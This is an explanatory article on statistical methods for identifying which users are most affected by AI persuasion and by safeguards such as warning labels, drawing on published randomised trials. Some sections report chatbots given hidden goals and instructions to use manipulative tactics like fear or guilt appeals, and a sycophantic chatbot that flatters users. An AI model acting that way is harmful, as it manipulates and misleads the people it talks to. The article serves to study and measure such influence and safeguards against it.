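# Finding which users are most affected by AI persuasion and by safeguards against it

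## How the effect of an AI system can differ between users

AI persuasion is the use of an artificial intelligence system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, to change what people believe, prefer or do. Researchers measure it in randomised trials and use similar trials to test safeguards, which are warnings, labels, reminders, verification tools or changes in a model's behaviour that aim to protect users from unwanted influence. They normally report a single average effect as the main result. But people differ in what they already believe, how much they know about a subject and how much they trust a machine, and a conversation that has little effect on most users may have a large effect on a few. Statisticians call this variation treatment effect heterogeneity. To find the users who are most affected, researchers must first be exact about what a trial measures.

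### Persuasion trials and safeguard trials

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on 76,977 UK adults that used a close to standard design. Each participant received one political issue at random and rated a position on it using three items, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The treatment group then exchanged two to ten turns of text with a language model instructed to argue for the position, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then answered the same items again. The effect is the treatment group's mean second rating minus the control group's, and it averaged 9.4 percentage points, where one percentage point is one unit on the scale.

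Studies differ in what the control group does and in whether the outcome is an action. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), control participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, so both groups spent time talking to an AI and only the persuasion differed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that people who had talked to the AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition.

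A control group is needed even when every participant gives a rating before the conversation, because people's answers vary from one time to the next. Someone whose settled view is near 70 may happen to answer 85 the first time, and their second answer will then probably be lower, whatever the chatbot does. If the chatbot was arguing against the position, that drop looks like persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had their chatbot argue against each participant's first answer, except that it argued in a random direction when the answer was between 40 and 60. They therefore warn that their overall before-to-after changes are "not clean causal estimates of persuasion". This matters for finding the most affected users, because in a design like this one, ranking people by raw change would tend to put those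 with extreme first answers near the top even if the chatbot had no influence. The first rating is still useful, because adjusting for it makes the estimated effect more precise and because effects may differ between people with different first ratings.

In a typical safeguard trial, everyone talks to the persuasive chatbot and researchers randomise which safeguard each person gets. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI, and a third saw that notice along with the chatbot's persuasive aim and its instructions. All groups used the same chatbot, and its server never received the participant's group, so its replies could not depend on the label. Support for the policy rose by 12.6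 points without a label, by 13.1 with the AI notice and by 6.3 with the fuller disclosure. The effect of each safeguard is the difference from the group without a label. This was close to zero for the AI notice, while the fuller disclosure reduced the rise by about 6.8 points in the preregistered statistical model. Nobody in this trial had a neutral conversation, so the 12.6-point rise is only a before-to-after change.

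Control participants in a persuasion trial receive no AI persuasion, but in a safeguard trial they receive it without the safeguard.

Researchers can also measure an effect without a first rating, because random assignment makes the groups comparable from the start. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. Participants were randomly assigned to groups that differed only in the banner above the chat. Afterwards they rated how far they had been in the right and whether they meant to repair the relationship. The more explicit banners lowered trust in the chatbot but did not reliably change either rating.

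### Potential outcomes and the missing half

The standard notation, which Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, use for this problem, gives every person two potential outcomes. For user *i*, Y_i(1) is the rating after the persuasive chatbot and Y_i(0) is the rating the same user would give after the control condition. The individual effect is the difference:

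τ_i = Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)

In a safeguard trial, all users have the persuasive conversation, and each is coded 1 if they saw the warning and 0 if they did not. If higher ratings mean more movement towards the chatbot's position, the effect of a protective warning is a negative number.

Each user goes into one arm of the experiment, so one of their two outcomes is always missing. Athey and Imbens use the established name for this, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". A bigger sample does not solve it, because it only adds more people with one outcome each. Putting the same person through both conditions does not solve it either without further assumptions, because the first conversation can change how they respond to the second.

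Averages escape the problem. The average effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the mean over the study population, and the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

We can estimate the right-hand side without observing both outcomes for the same person. Random assignment makes the users in the chatbot arm a random sample of all users, so their mean rating estimates E[Y(1)], and the mean rating in the control arm estimates E[Y(0)]. This assumes that one user's rating doesn't depend on which arm other users were assigned to, which is plausible when people chat alone online. It also assumes that people don't drop out of one arm selectively.

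The conditional effect restricts the average to people who share given characteristics:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

X might be age, party, the first rating, or a list of such variables, and x is a particular value of X. The estimate works for the same reason as before. If a coin toss assigned everyone to an arm, it also assigned everyone over 60, so the two arms are comparable within that group.

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) treats these quantities as one formula, conditioned on different amounts of information about users. Using no information gives the average effect, using group membership gives that group's average, and using all measured characteristics gives the finest conditional effect the data can support. Adding information preserves more of the variation between people but makes the effect harder to estimate, because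 fewer users share each combination of values. Even the finest conditional effect is not an individual's effect, since two users with the same age, party, education and first rating can still react differently to the same chatbot. In practice, "the most affected users" therefore means the most affected kind of user that researchers can describe with what they measured.

A moderator is a characteristic along which the effect differs, and it must predate the treatment. In the trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the fuller disclosure made participants argue back more in their heads, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. If an analyst compared the disclosure's effect among heavy counterarguers with its effect among everyone else, the disclosure would have partly determined who was in each group, so random assignment would no longer ensure that the warned and unwarned members of a group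 were alike. Age and the first rating avoid this problem because the disclosure cannot change them.

A moderator does not necessarily cause the difference in effect between users. Researchers randomise the chatbot but not how much people know about politics, and those who know little may also be younger or less interested. In their 2026 trial, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who began with less support for the position. They note that this may partly be because people who already agreed had less room to change.

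### A worked example

Take 1,000 users. A chatbot moves 900 of them by 2 points and the other 100 by 12. The average effect is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3

No user moved by the average of 3 points. Users in the large group moved by 2 points, so the average overstates the effect on them by half. Users in the small group moved by 12 points, which is four times the average.

A trial never sees those 2s and 12s directly. It yields four cell means, one for each combination of group and arm. Suppose researchers knew beforehand who belonged to which group and sent half of each to the chatbot and half to the control condition, with these invented results:

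| Group | Mean rating, control | Mean rating, chatbot | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group (900 users) | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| Small group (100 users) | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| Everyone (1,000 users) | 49 | 52 | 3 |

Each group's effect is its chatbot mean minus its control mean. The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

(52 − 40) − (52 − 50) = 12 − 2 = 10

Researchers usually get the same number from a regression. Let W be 1 for users in the chatbot arm and 0 for the rest, and let G be 1 for members of the small group and 0 for the rest. The four means then fit

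rating = 50 + 2W − 10G + 10WG

The 2 is the effect in the large group. The −10 is the gap in opinion between the groups when nobody tries to persuade them. The 10 in front of WG is the interaction. Researchers who say they tested whether a characteristic moderates an effect have usually tested whether the interaction coefficient differs from zero.

An analyst needs all four cells. Both groups stand at 52 after the conversation, so looking only at chatbot users would show no difference between them. The opposite mistake, probably more common, is to see that two groups give different answers and conclude that they respond differently to the treatment. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, participants who began with less support for the policy reported more anger and more counterarguing. But there was no significant interaction between prior support and the disclosure, so the study gives no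 clear evidence that the disclosure affected sceptics differently.

The table also cannot show how the effect varies among the users behind each average. The 100 users with an average effect of 12 could be 50 people who moved 24 points and 50 who did not move, and the four means would be the same. Only another characteristic, measured in advance, could separate the two groups.

Real trials show similar but less extreme contrasts. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with the position. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a trial around the 2024 US presidential election in which a chatbot raised support for its candidate by around 2 to 3 points and was more successful with people who initially opposed that candidate than with existing supporters.

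### Who needs the answer

Evaluators need conditional effects because a model with a modest average effect may still be a strong persuader for some people. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, presents its research into what makes AI persuasive as a way to find where the real risks lie and to design safeguards. An average alone cannot show whether such a risk falls mainly on one kind of user. Developers need conditional effects to decide whether a change in a model's behaviour is worth making for everyone. Regulators already face a similar question. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, applicable since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, and such a notice could have an average effect near zero and still help some users. Ibrahim and colleagues note that some American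 bills would require warnings aimed especially at protecting minors. About 60 per cent of the participants in their own sample were between 25 and 44, so its average is weak evidence about teenagers.

Breaking a trial's results down by every recorded characteristic and naming the group with the biggest effect overstates that effect, in addition to producing the false positives that come with running many tests. Athey and Imbens show why with a rule that separates two groups only when the gap between them exceeds a threshold. The gap is an unbiased estimate if the analyst always reports it, but gaps that exceed the threshold are disproportionately those that chance has enlarged, so the reported figure is too large on average. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, about what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recorded before the conversation, the estimated effect in a group of 100 users,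 split evenly between the arms, has a standard error of 5 points before any adjustment for first ratings. Even if the chatbot moved every user by exactly 3 points, roughly one such group in forty would show an effect of 13 or more.

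## Deciding what "most affected" should mean

The users "most affected" by a chatbot could be those who end up worst off, those whose answers changed most, those on whom the chatbot had the largest effect, or those whom a safeguard helps most. These can be four different groups, and published trials sometimes present evidence about one as evidence about another.

### Four formulas

Safeguards add a second condition to the notation. Let Y(p, s) be the rating a user would give at the end, where p is 1 for a persuasive conversation and 0 for a neutral one, and s is 1 with the safeguard and 0 without it. Let B be the rating before the conversation. Suppose the chatbot argues for a false claim, so that a higher rating is worse. For users with characteristics x, the four quantities are:

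- outcome: E[Y(1,0) | X = x]
- change: E[Y(1,0) − B | X = x]
- effect: E[Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | X = x]
- protection: E[Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | X = x] − E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | X = x]

Protection is the persuasion effect without the safeguard minus the persuasion effect with it, so a safeguard that helps gets a positive number.

In the invented example below, each quantity identifies a different kind of user as most affected. The middle columns give mean final ratings, and the warning makes no difference to people who have a neutral chat.

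| Kind of user | First rating | After neutral chat | After persuasive chat | After persuasive chat with warning | Change | Effect | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced | 88 | 88 | 90 | 89 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hasty | 20 | 38 | 44 | 41 | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| Open-minded | 50 | 50 | 65 | 63 | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| Cautious | 40 | 40 | 50 | 41 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Convinced users finish with the worst beliefs, but they held nearly the same beliefs before they used the chatbot. Hasty users' answers change the most, by 24 points, but these users misread the first question, and 18 of those points would have appeared after a neutral chat too. The chatbot has its largest effect on open-minded users, who mostly ignore the warning. Cautious users take the warning seriously and benefit most from it.

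Outcome and change each contain the effect plus something that the chatbot did not cause:

outcome = effect + E[Y(0,0) | X = x]

change = effect + E[Y(0,0) − B | X = x]

Ranking users by outcome or by change therefore gives the right order only if the extra term is about the same for everyone.

Which of the four meanings is right depends on the purpose. A service that corrects false beliefs should look for convinced users, whatever made them believe the claim. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous the chatbot is needs to measure the effect. Someone with a limited number of warnings to place needs to measure protection, because a warning prevents 2 points of movement in an open-minded user and 9 in a cautious one.

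### Comparing outcomes instead of effects

In the largest study to compare countries, outcomes are easy to mistake for effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments in which Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. A third of the participants read cards that favoured one side, and the rest chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal. In one of the chatbot groups, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

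The researchers recorded four yes-or-no outcomes: whether a participant's belief became stronger, whether it flipped to the other side, whether they agreed to an action such as signing a petition, and whether they committed money. They used odds ratios to compare each chatbot arm with the cards. If a share p of people sign, the odds of signing are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio is the odds in one arm divided by the odds in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Because the cards also argued for one side, these ratios measure the chatbot's advantage over a written pitch, which is narrower than its total influence.

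Akbulut and colleagues compared countries differently, pooling all three arms and testing whether each outcome was equally common in the three countries. The rates differed in all 12 tests, and 22 of 24 follow-up comparisons between India and a Western country were significant. They take this as evidence that findings about AI manipulation in one region may not apply in another.

That may well be true, but these tests cannot establish it. With arms of equal size, the pooled rate in a country is the rate after the cards plus a third of the sum of the two chatbot effects. For example, 45 per cent of Indian participants might sign after the cards and 47 per cent after either chatbot, while in the UK the figures might be 25 and 35 per cent. The pooled rates would then be about 46 per cent in India and 32 per cent in the UK, although the chatbot had five times the effect in the UK. The appendices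 give counts and odds ratios for each arm with the countries combined, and outcome rates for each country with the arms combined, so they don't show whether the chatbot influenced Indian participants more than British ones, less, or equally. That would require an odds ratio for each country and a test of whether the ratios differ, which others could calculate if the researchers release their data as they intend.

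The study's figures for finance and health show how misleading a pooled rate can be. Among participants whose belief could become stronger, the cards alone strengthened it for 17 per cent in finance and 58 per cent in health. The chatbot with manipulative instructions did so for 49 per cent in finance and 59 per cent in health, so its effect relative to the cards was about 32 percentage points in finance and 1 in health. Comparing the topics by the rate pooled across all three arms, as the study compares countries, would instead suggest that people were more affected in health, where the pooled rate was 55 per cent, than in finance, where it was 36 per cent.

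Even odds ratios for each country would need careful interpretation. Indian participants discussed different policies and investment funds from the other participants, and their bonus was ₹180 rather than £3 or $3. Any of these differences could cause a difference in effect.

### Splitting by something the treatment can change

A moderator must predate the treatment. In trials that last for weeks, researchers are often tempted to break this rule, because how much people use the chatbot looks like an obvious way to find those who are vulnerable. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomised the kind of conversation and the form of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice). At the end they measured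 loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

In their main analysis, the researchers held daily use constant and found slightly less loneliness and dependence with either voice than with text. When they let the difference vary with daily use, the advantages faded among heavier users, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. The researchers suggest that long use may cancel the benefits of voice.

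The form of the chatbot affected how long people used it. Average use was 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Comparing people who spent the same time on different forms therefore means comparing different kinds of people, because someone who spent six minutes a day was typical of the engaging-voice arm but keener than most text users.

Comparing heavy users of different chatbots can show an effect where there is none. In an invented example, half of all users are keen and have a loneliness score of 3, the other half are casual and score 2, and no chatbot changes anyone's score. With text, only the keen users become heavy users, so heavy users average 3. With the engaging voice, half of the casual users also become heavy users, so the average is 2.67. The voice therefore seems to reduce loneliness among heavy users by a third of a point.

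*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same trial, sorted participants into ten equal groups by total use. The heaviest users became more dependent and socialised less. This usefully describes who was doing badly, but it doesn't establish that heavy use was the cause, since lonely people may also seek out the chatbot more. The most common assignment in the top tenth was the engaging voice with no set topic, so the treatment had also affected who was in that group.

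A variable that sounds like a baseline can have the same problem. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and socialising before the trial began, but first measured dependence and problematic use after participants had spent a week with the chatbot. They report that, among people with high initial dependence, the engaging voice lowered final dependence compared with text. But that first week of voice or text could already have influenced who counted as highly dependent.

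The trial's first questionnaire provided safe alternatives. About 47 per cent of participants already used ChatGPT's text mode at least a few times a week, and about 72 per cent had never used a companion chatbot. An analyst can test whether the difference between voice and text depends on such habits. The researchers found that people who had used companion chatbots before ended up more dependent, but this compares final outcomes between kinds of people. Because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, analysts cannot use it to determine whom chatbot use itself affected most. To find out whether longer use harms people, researchers would have to randomise how long participants use a chatbot.

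### Reading change by starting level

The first rating does predate the treatment, so it is a legitimate moderator. It misleads when the analyst looks at changes within one arm, because extreme answers drift back towards the average whatever the chatbot does. The size of this drift, called regression to the mean, is predictable. Suppose ratings average μ, have the same spread on both occasions, and correlate at r between the occasions when nobody tries to persuade anyone. People who first answered b will then answer, on average, about

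μ + r(b − μ)

so that their expected change is −(1 − r)(b − μ). With μ at 50 and r at 0.8, people who started at 10 rise by 8 points and people who started at 90 fall by 8. If a chatbot then adds 5 points to everybody, the low starters seem to gain 13 and the high starters to lose 3. An analyst who trusted those figures would report a strong effect on opponents and a backlash among supporters, and both would be wrong.

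In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of two candidates in elections in the US, Canada and Poland. Participants rated how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Among Mark Carney's supporters in Canada who talked to a chatbot that favoured him, those who had started below 100 rose by 5.44 points, and those who had started at 100 fell by 1.23. These figures alone don't show that the chatbot mobilised hesitant supporters and put off committed ones, because a person who starts at 100 can only stay there or fall, with or without a chatbot.

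The effect was smaller in the randomised comparison, where Carney supporters who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot ended up only 0.45 points more likely to vote than those who talked to his opponent's chatbot (interval −1.75 to 2.65). The evidence that this difference depended on the starting level fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

Comparing the two arms at each starting level solves this problem, because regression to the mean affects both equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Fang and colleagues could not make this comparison for chatbot use as a whole. People who began their trial very lonely were less lonely at the end, but the researchers note that regression to the mean or the limits of the scale could explain the change.

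### Ignoring the ends of the scale

Comparing arms does not solve every problem with starting levels. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the median Trump supporter was already at 100, the top of the scale, for likelihood of voting. The pro-Trump chatbot raised that likelihood by 4.02 points compared with the pro-Harris one among Trump supporters who started below 100, but by only 0.80 among those at 100. For Harris supporters and the pro-Harris chatbot, the figures were 5.16 and 0.53. Nobody at 100 could rise, so the small differences there must come from people falling less after one chatbot than after the other. The researchers chose this split after the fact. Their planned test, which used the full range of starting values, found the same pattern, but it was significant only for Trump supporters.

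Whether a ceiling hides an effect depends on what the scale measures. If 100 means that a person will certainly vote, persuasion can't make them more likely to vote, and the small effect is real. But two people who both answer 100 when asked if they agree with a policy may hold that view with very different conviction, and a chatbot could strengthen their conviction without changing their answer. A ceiling may therefore explain some of the gap that Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026, when AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of starting agreement and 3.7 at the 75th.

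Ceilings can also make a trait look like a moderator when it isn't one. If older participants start at 90 and younger ones at 50, the chatbot will probably seem to affect the young more, even if age itself makes no difference to persuasion. Two simple checks are to compare old and young people who gave the same first rating, and to repeat the analysis without people near the end of the scale.

Some researchers measure belief change relative to the room left on the scale, which can make people who start near the end look more affected. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half of the distance to the end of the scale. A participant who started at 60 had to reach 80, while one who started at 90 had to reach only 95. If a chatbot added 10 points to both, only the second person's belief would count as strengthened.

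### Percentage points and odds ratios

For yes-or-no outcomes, the choice of scale can decide which group counts as more affected. Take two invented groups, one of people who seldom sign petitions and one of people who often do:

| Group | Sign after neutral chat | Sign after persuasive chat | Effect in percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom sign | 5% | 10% | 5 | 2.11 |
| Often sign | 50% | 62% | 12 | 1.63 |

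The chatbot's effect in percentage points is more than twice as large for people who often sign as for people who seldom do, but its effect as an odds ratio is larger for people who seldom sign. Both calculations are correct, and the interaction reverses because they measure the effect on different scales.

A difference between groups can also vanish when the effect is measured on another scale. In the public policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the chatbot without manipulative instructions raised petition signing from 33.6 to 38.8 per cent and donating from 12.1 to 14.6 per cent. Both odds ratios are 1.25, but the increases are 5.2 and 2.5 percentage points. These are two outcomes in the same people, but the arithmetic would be the same for one outcome in two groups. An analyst who used odds ratios would then report no interaction, while one who used percentage points would report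 that one group was about twice as affected.

Percentage points are usually better than odds ratios for finding the most affected users, because they translate directly into numbers of people. An effect of 12 points means 12 extra signatures for every 100 users. Odds ratios suit some statistical models and cannot imply a share above 100 per cent, but a large ratio may correspond to only a handful of people. Either scale will show a difference between two groups if a chatbot affects only one of them, and opposite effects if it raises signing in one and lowers it in the other.

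### What counts as protection

A persuasion trial with no safeguard in either arm reveals nothing about protection. In a two-arm safeguard trial, where everyone meets the persuasive chatbot, the difference between the arms is

E[Y(1,0)] − E[Y(1,1)] = protection + (E[Y(0,0)] − E[Y(0,1)])

The term in brackets is the effect of the warning on people whom nobody tries to persuade. If it is zero, the two-arm trial identifies protection. Assuming it is zero is reasonable for a plain notice that the user is talking to an AI, but less so for a warning that names the policy the chatbot will promote, since this may make people suspicious of the policy itself.

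To test the assumption, researchers need all four combinations, as in this invented trial:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 50 | 47 |
| Persuasive chat | 60 | 53 |

The chatbot raises support by 10 points without the warning and by 6 with it, so the warning's protection is 4 points. Comparing only the two chatbot arms would have given 7, because the warning lowers support by 3 points even when nobody argues for the policy. To find who is protected most, an analyst calculates the same difference of differences within each group of users.

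Four arms are not always practical or necessary. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's fuller disclosure, for example, revealed a persuasive aim, which would have been false above a neutral chat. A regulator who only wants to know how a compulsory label would affect users of persuasive chatbots may care about the full 7 points, whatever their source.

A third arm, with a neutral chat and no warning, is worth including when researchers want to state what share of the persuasion a safeguard removed. The fuller disclosure roughly halved the rise in support, but without that arm we can't conclude that it removed half of the persuasion. The share is also hard to estimate from Orchinik and Rand's experiments. Unwarned participants moved 8.42 points in the chatbot's direction, but the interval runs from 0.50 to 16.34, so any share calculated from that figure would be very uncertain.

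Which group a safeguard protects most can depend on whether the reduction in persuasion is measured in points or as a share of the original effect. Suppose a warning cuts the persuasion effect from 20 to 15 points in one group and from 6 to 2 in another. The reduction is larger in the first group when measured in points (5 versus 4), but larger in the second as a share of the original effect (two thirds versus a quarter).

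People can notice a warning, or think less of the chatbot because of it, without being protected from persuasion. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, 97.8 per cent of the people who saw the plain AI notice could recall it afterwards, yet the researchers could rule out an average effect on persuasion larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their banners changed how people saw a flattering chatbot but did not reliably change its influence. They add that a warning may give users a false sense of understanding the system, a feeling that earlier research has linked to greater reliance on AI advice, so a warning could even make users easier to influence. A group whose trust in the chatbot falls sharply after a warning is therefore not necessarily protected by it.

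### Attitudes and actions

Which users are most affected may also depend on whether the outcome is an opinion or an action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 UK adults that measured both. Participants rated their support for a cause before and after talking to a chatbot, and could then sign a real petition with their name and email address or direct money to the organisation behind it. On average, both opinions and actions changed. In the second experiment, the chatbot raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations.

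The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it had the smallest effect on signing of the eight, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that could draw on all the others.

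These correlations compare conditions, but they do not show whether the same people moved on both outcomes. They also rest on 15 and eight noisy estimates, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. An exploratory analysis that divided participants by their prior support for the cause provides more direct evidence. Attitudes moved mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and behaviour moved mainly among people who did. The researchers concluded that a ceiling on the attitude scale could not explain this pattern. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the US, where candidate preference moved mostly among a candidate's opponents and the stated likelihood of voting moved mostly among supporters.

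This makes sense, since a supporter who hasn't yet signed needs a prompt rather than an argument, while a sceptic can come to view a cause more favourably and still be unwilling to sign. An evaluator who measured only attitudes would call the sceptics most affected and overlook the people whose behaviour the chatbot changed most. The result is tentative because the researchers did not plan the split in advance and measured the effect on signing in percentage points. If supporters sign more often to begin with, odds ratios might show a smaller gap.

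Looking for signatures among the people whose attitudes rose would not answer the question any better, because it would again split people by something the chatbot influenced. The sound approach is to form groups from characteristics measured beforehand and estimate both effects in each, keeping the outcomes separate. In their first study, Orchinik and Rand combined reported attitudes and a real-money donation decision into a single scale. That is a sensible way to estimate an average, but if a warning protected one group's opinions and another group's donations, both groups could show the same moderate effect on the combined scale.

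## Designing a trial that can detect differences between users

Researchers usually make a trial just large enough to detect its average effect. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparing methods to assess treatment effect heterogeneity in general parametric regression models* that clinical trials planned this way give limited information about subgroups. Persuasion trials have the same problem. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) aimed for about 1,000 completed conversations with each class of human persuader in their study of expert persuaders. That is plenty for comparing the classes, but a group that makes up 5 per cent of participants would supply only about 50 conversations per class.

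### How precision falls in a small group

Suppose researchers assign N people to two equal arms, and let σ be the standard deviation of the final ratings within an arm. Each arm's mean has variance σ²/(N/2), and the variance of a difference between two independent means is the sum of their variances. The standard error of the average effect is therefore

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

A subgroup with share q has qN members, so the standard error of the effect is 2σ/√(qN) among them and 2σ/√((1 − q)N) among everyone else. The variances add again, which gives the standard error of the difference between the two effects:

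√(4σ²/(qN) + 4σ²/((1 − q)N)) = 2σ/√(Nq(1 − q))

Trial planners usually aim for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, this requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the true effect must be another 0.84 higher for 80 per cent of estimates to do so.

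Take a trial with 2,000 people and a σ of 12 points after adjusting for the first rating. (Raw ratings with a standard deviation of 25 give about this figure if first and final ratings correlate at 0.88.) The average effect has a standard error of 0.54 points, so the smallest average effect that the trial can detect with 80 per cent power is 1.5 points. Differences between a subgroup and everyone else have to be much larger:

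| Subgroup's share | Members | Standard error of the difference | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 1.07 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 400 | 1.34 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 200 | 1.79 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 100 | 2.46 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 20 | 5.39 | 15.1 |

If a chatbot moved a 5 per cent subgroup by 6 points and everyone else by 3, fewer than one in four such trials would find a significant difference. Reaching 80 per cent power would take about 10,600 people. If the smaller trial finds no significant difference, that is weak evidence that the subgroup responds like everyone else. The confidence interval for the difference is more informative, and it would extend almost 5 points either side of the estimate.

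### The sixteen-times rule

Andrew Gelman gives a rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). When two groups are equally large, the difference in effect between them (the interaction) has twice the standard error of the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, it is four times smaller relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a trial needs 16 times as many people to estimate the interaction with the same relative precision as the average effect.

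If a trial has 80 per cent power to detect the average effect, it has only about 10 per cent power to detect a difference half that large between two equal-sized groups of users. Estimates of that difference that do reach significance overstate it more than threefold on average.

The figure of 16 assumes an interaction half the size of the average effect, which Gelman (2023) describes as a reasonable default. This would be the case if a treatment had an effect of 25 in one group and 15 in the other. If the effects are 30 and 10, the interaction equals the average effect and the multiplier falls to 4. If they are 40 and 0, it falls to 1. Smaller interactions require much larger samples. *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) used simulations and found a multiplier of 100 or more for interactions below a fifth of the overall effect.

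The rule also assumes groups of equal size. If r is the interaction divided by the average effect, the general multiplier is

1/(q(1 − q)r²)

The multiplier is 16 when q and r are both 0.5, but 84 for a 5 per cent subgroup with the same r. An effect concentrated in a few people can be easier to find than the rule suggests. In the earlier example, the chatbot moves 10 per cent of users by 12 points and the rest by 2, so the average effect is 3, the interaction is 10 and the multiplier is exactly 1. A trial just large enough to detect the average would have the same chance of detecting the difference, if researchers had recorded who belonged to the group.

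Most known interactions are small. Von Hippel and Schuetze (2025), in *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, cite a median of 0.05 standard deviations for published interactions in psychology. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is 1.25 points, and detecting it between two equal groups would take about 11,600 people even with σ reduced to 12. In the expert-persuader study, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge about the issue and 5.4 at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 13,600 conversations to find that gap.

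### What a safeguard trial adds

A trial that randomises both persuasion and the safeguard has four arms, and its estimate of protection is a difference between two differences. With N/4 people in each arm, the standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

This is twice the standard error in a two-arm trial, so estimating average protection with the same precision takes four times as many people. Comparing protection between a subgroup and everyone else has a standard error of 4σ/√(Nq(1 − q)). With 2,000 people and a σ of 12, the smallest detectable figures are:

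| Comparison | Two arms, both with persuasion | Four arms |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the safeguard | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Difference between two equal groups | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Difference between a 5% subgroup and the rest | 6.9 | 13.8 |

If the chatbot moves everyone by about 10 points, the four-arm trial cannot reliably detect any realistic difference in a warning's effect between a 5 per cent subgroup and everyone else. Even a warning that stopped all persuasion in the subgroup and none elsewhere would create a difference of only 10 points.

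Differences between larger groups are easier to detect, because AI persuasion is strong. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 10 points, a warning removes 5 of them on average, and it removes 2.5 points more in one half of the population than in the other. Detecting the persuasion takes about 45 people, detecting the protection about 720, and detecting the difference in protection about 11,600. That is 256 times as many people as detecting the persuasion takes, but a well-funded online trial can recruit them. Researchers who are confident that the warning does nothing in a neutral chat can drop the two neutral arms and need only a quarter of the sample.

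### Recruiting more of the group

The most direct remedy for a small subgroup is to oversample it, as von Hippel and Schuetze recommend. A large total sample is not enough, as they show with an evaluation of teacher training programmes that covered more than 5,000 teachers and 200,000 students. Half of the programmes had fewer than 30 teachers each, so most of their individual effects were too noisy to interpret.

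An oversampled trial no longer resembles the population, and its raw average gives the subgroup too much influence. To correct this, the analyst estimates the effect in each group and weights it by the group's true share:

average effect = q × (effect in the subgroup) + (1 − q) × (effect in everyone else)

Reweighting makes the average less precise, but moderate oversampling costs little. For the trial with 2,000 people and a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population:

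| Group's share of the sample | Smallest detectable difference | Smallest detectable average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 1.6 |
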